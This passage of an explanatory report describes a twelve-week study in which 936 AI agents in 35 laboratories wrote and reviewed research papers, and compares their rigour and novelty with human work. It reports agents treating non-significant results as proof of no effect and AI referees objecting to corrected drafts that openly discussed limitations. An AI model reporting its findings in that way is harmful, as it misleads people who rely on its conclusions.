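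A stronger model could make more difference. Pilot runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off produced much worse papers, and newer models have come out since. The task may also have encouraged weak negative papers, because the agents had to submit a paper even if they had no worthwhile result.

### A comparison of 936 agent studies with human work

*A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, studied AI agents in 35 laboratories, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (November 2026). According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), the laboratories were real, and their staff supplied the hardware, budgets and topics. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models.

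To measure rigour and novelty, the researchers matched 202 studies by AI agents with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models then rated the full texts on a 10-point scale, with authorship hidden.

| Property | Agents' lead over humans, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
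| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The ratings are also doubtful. The same study tested 21 set-ups in which a language model judged papers from the text alone, and all 21 failed a simple check with scrambled text.

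A second comparison, on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), used more concrete criteria. The researchers compared the agents' 125 main studies on this subject with 166 papers accepted at leading conferences. They found a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting in 90% of the human papers and 20% of the agent studies. Among the human papers, 76% proposed a solution that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of the agent studies. The gap is probably smaller for typical human work, because these papers had already passed peer review.

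Many of the agents also misread their own results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that there was no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so these papers could report every number accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion.

One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly discussed the limitation. A guest editor then wrote programs to test 276 of the referees' criticisms on the papers' data. The paper's main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 tests of major criticisms and in 24 of the 120 tests of minor ones.
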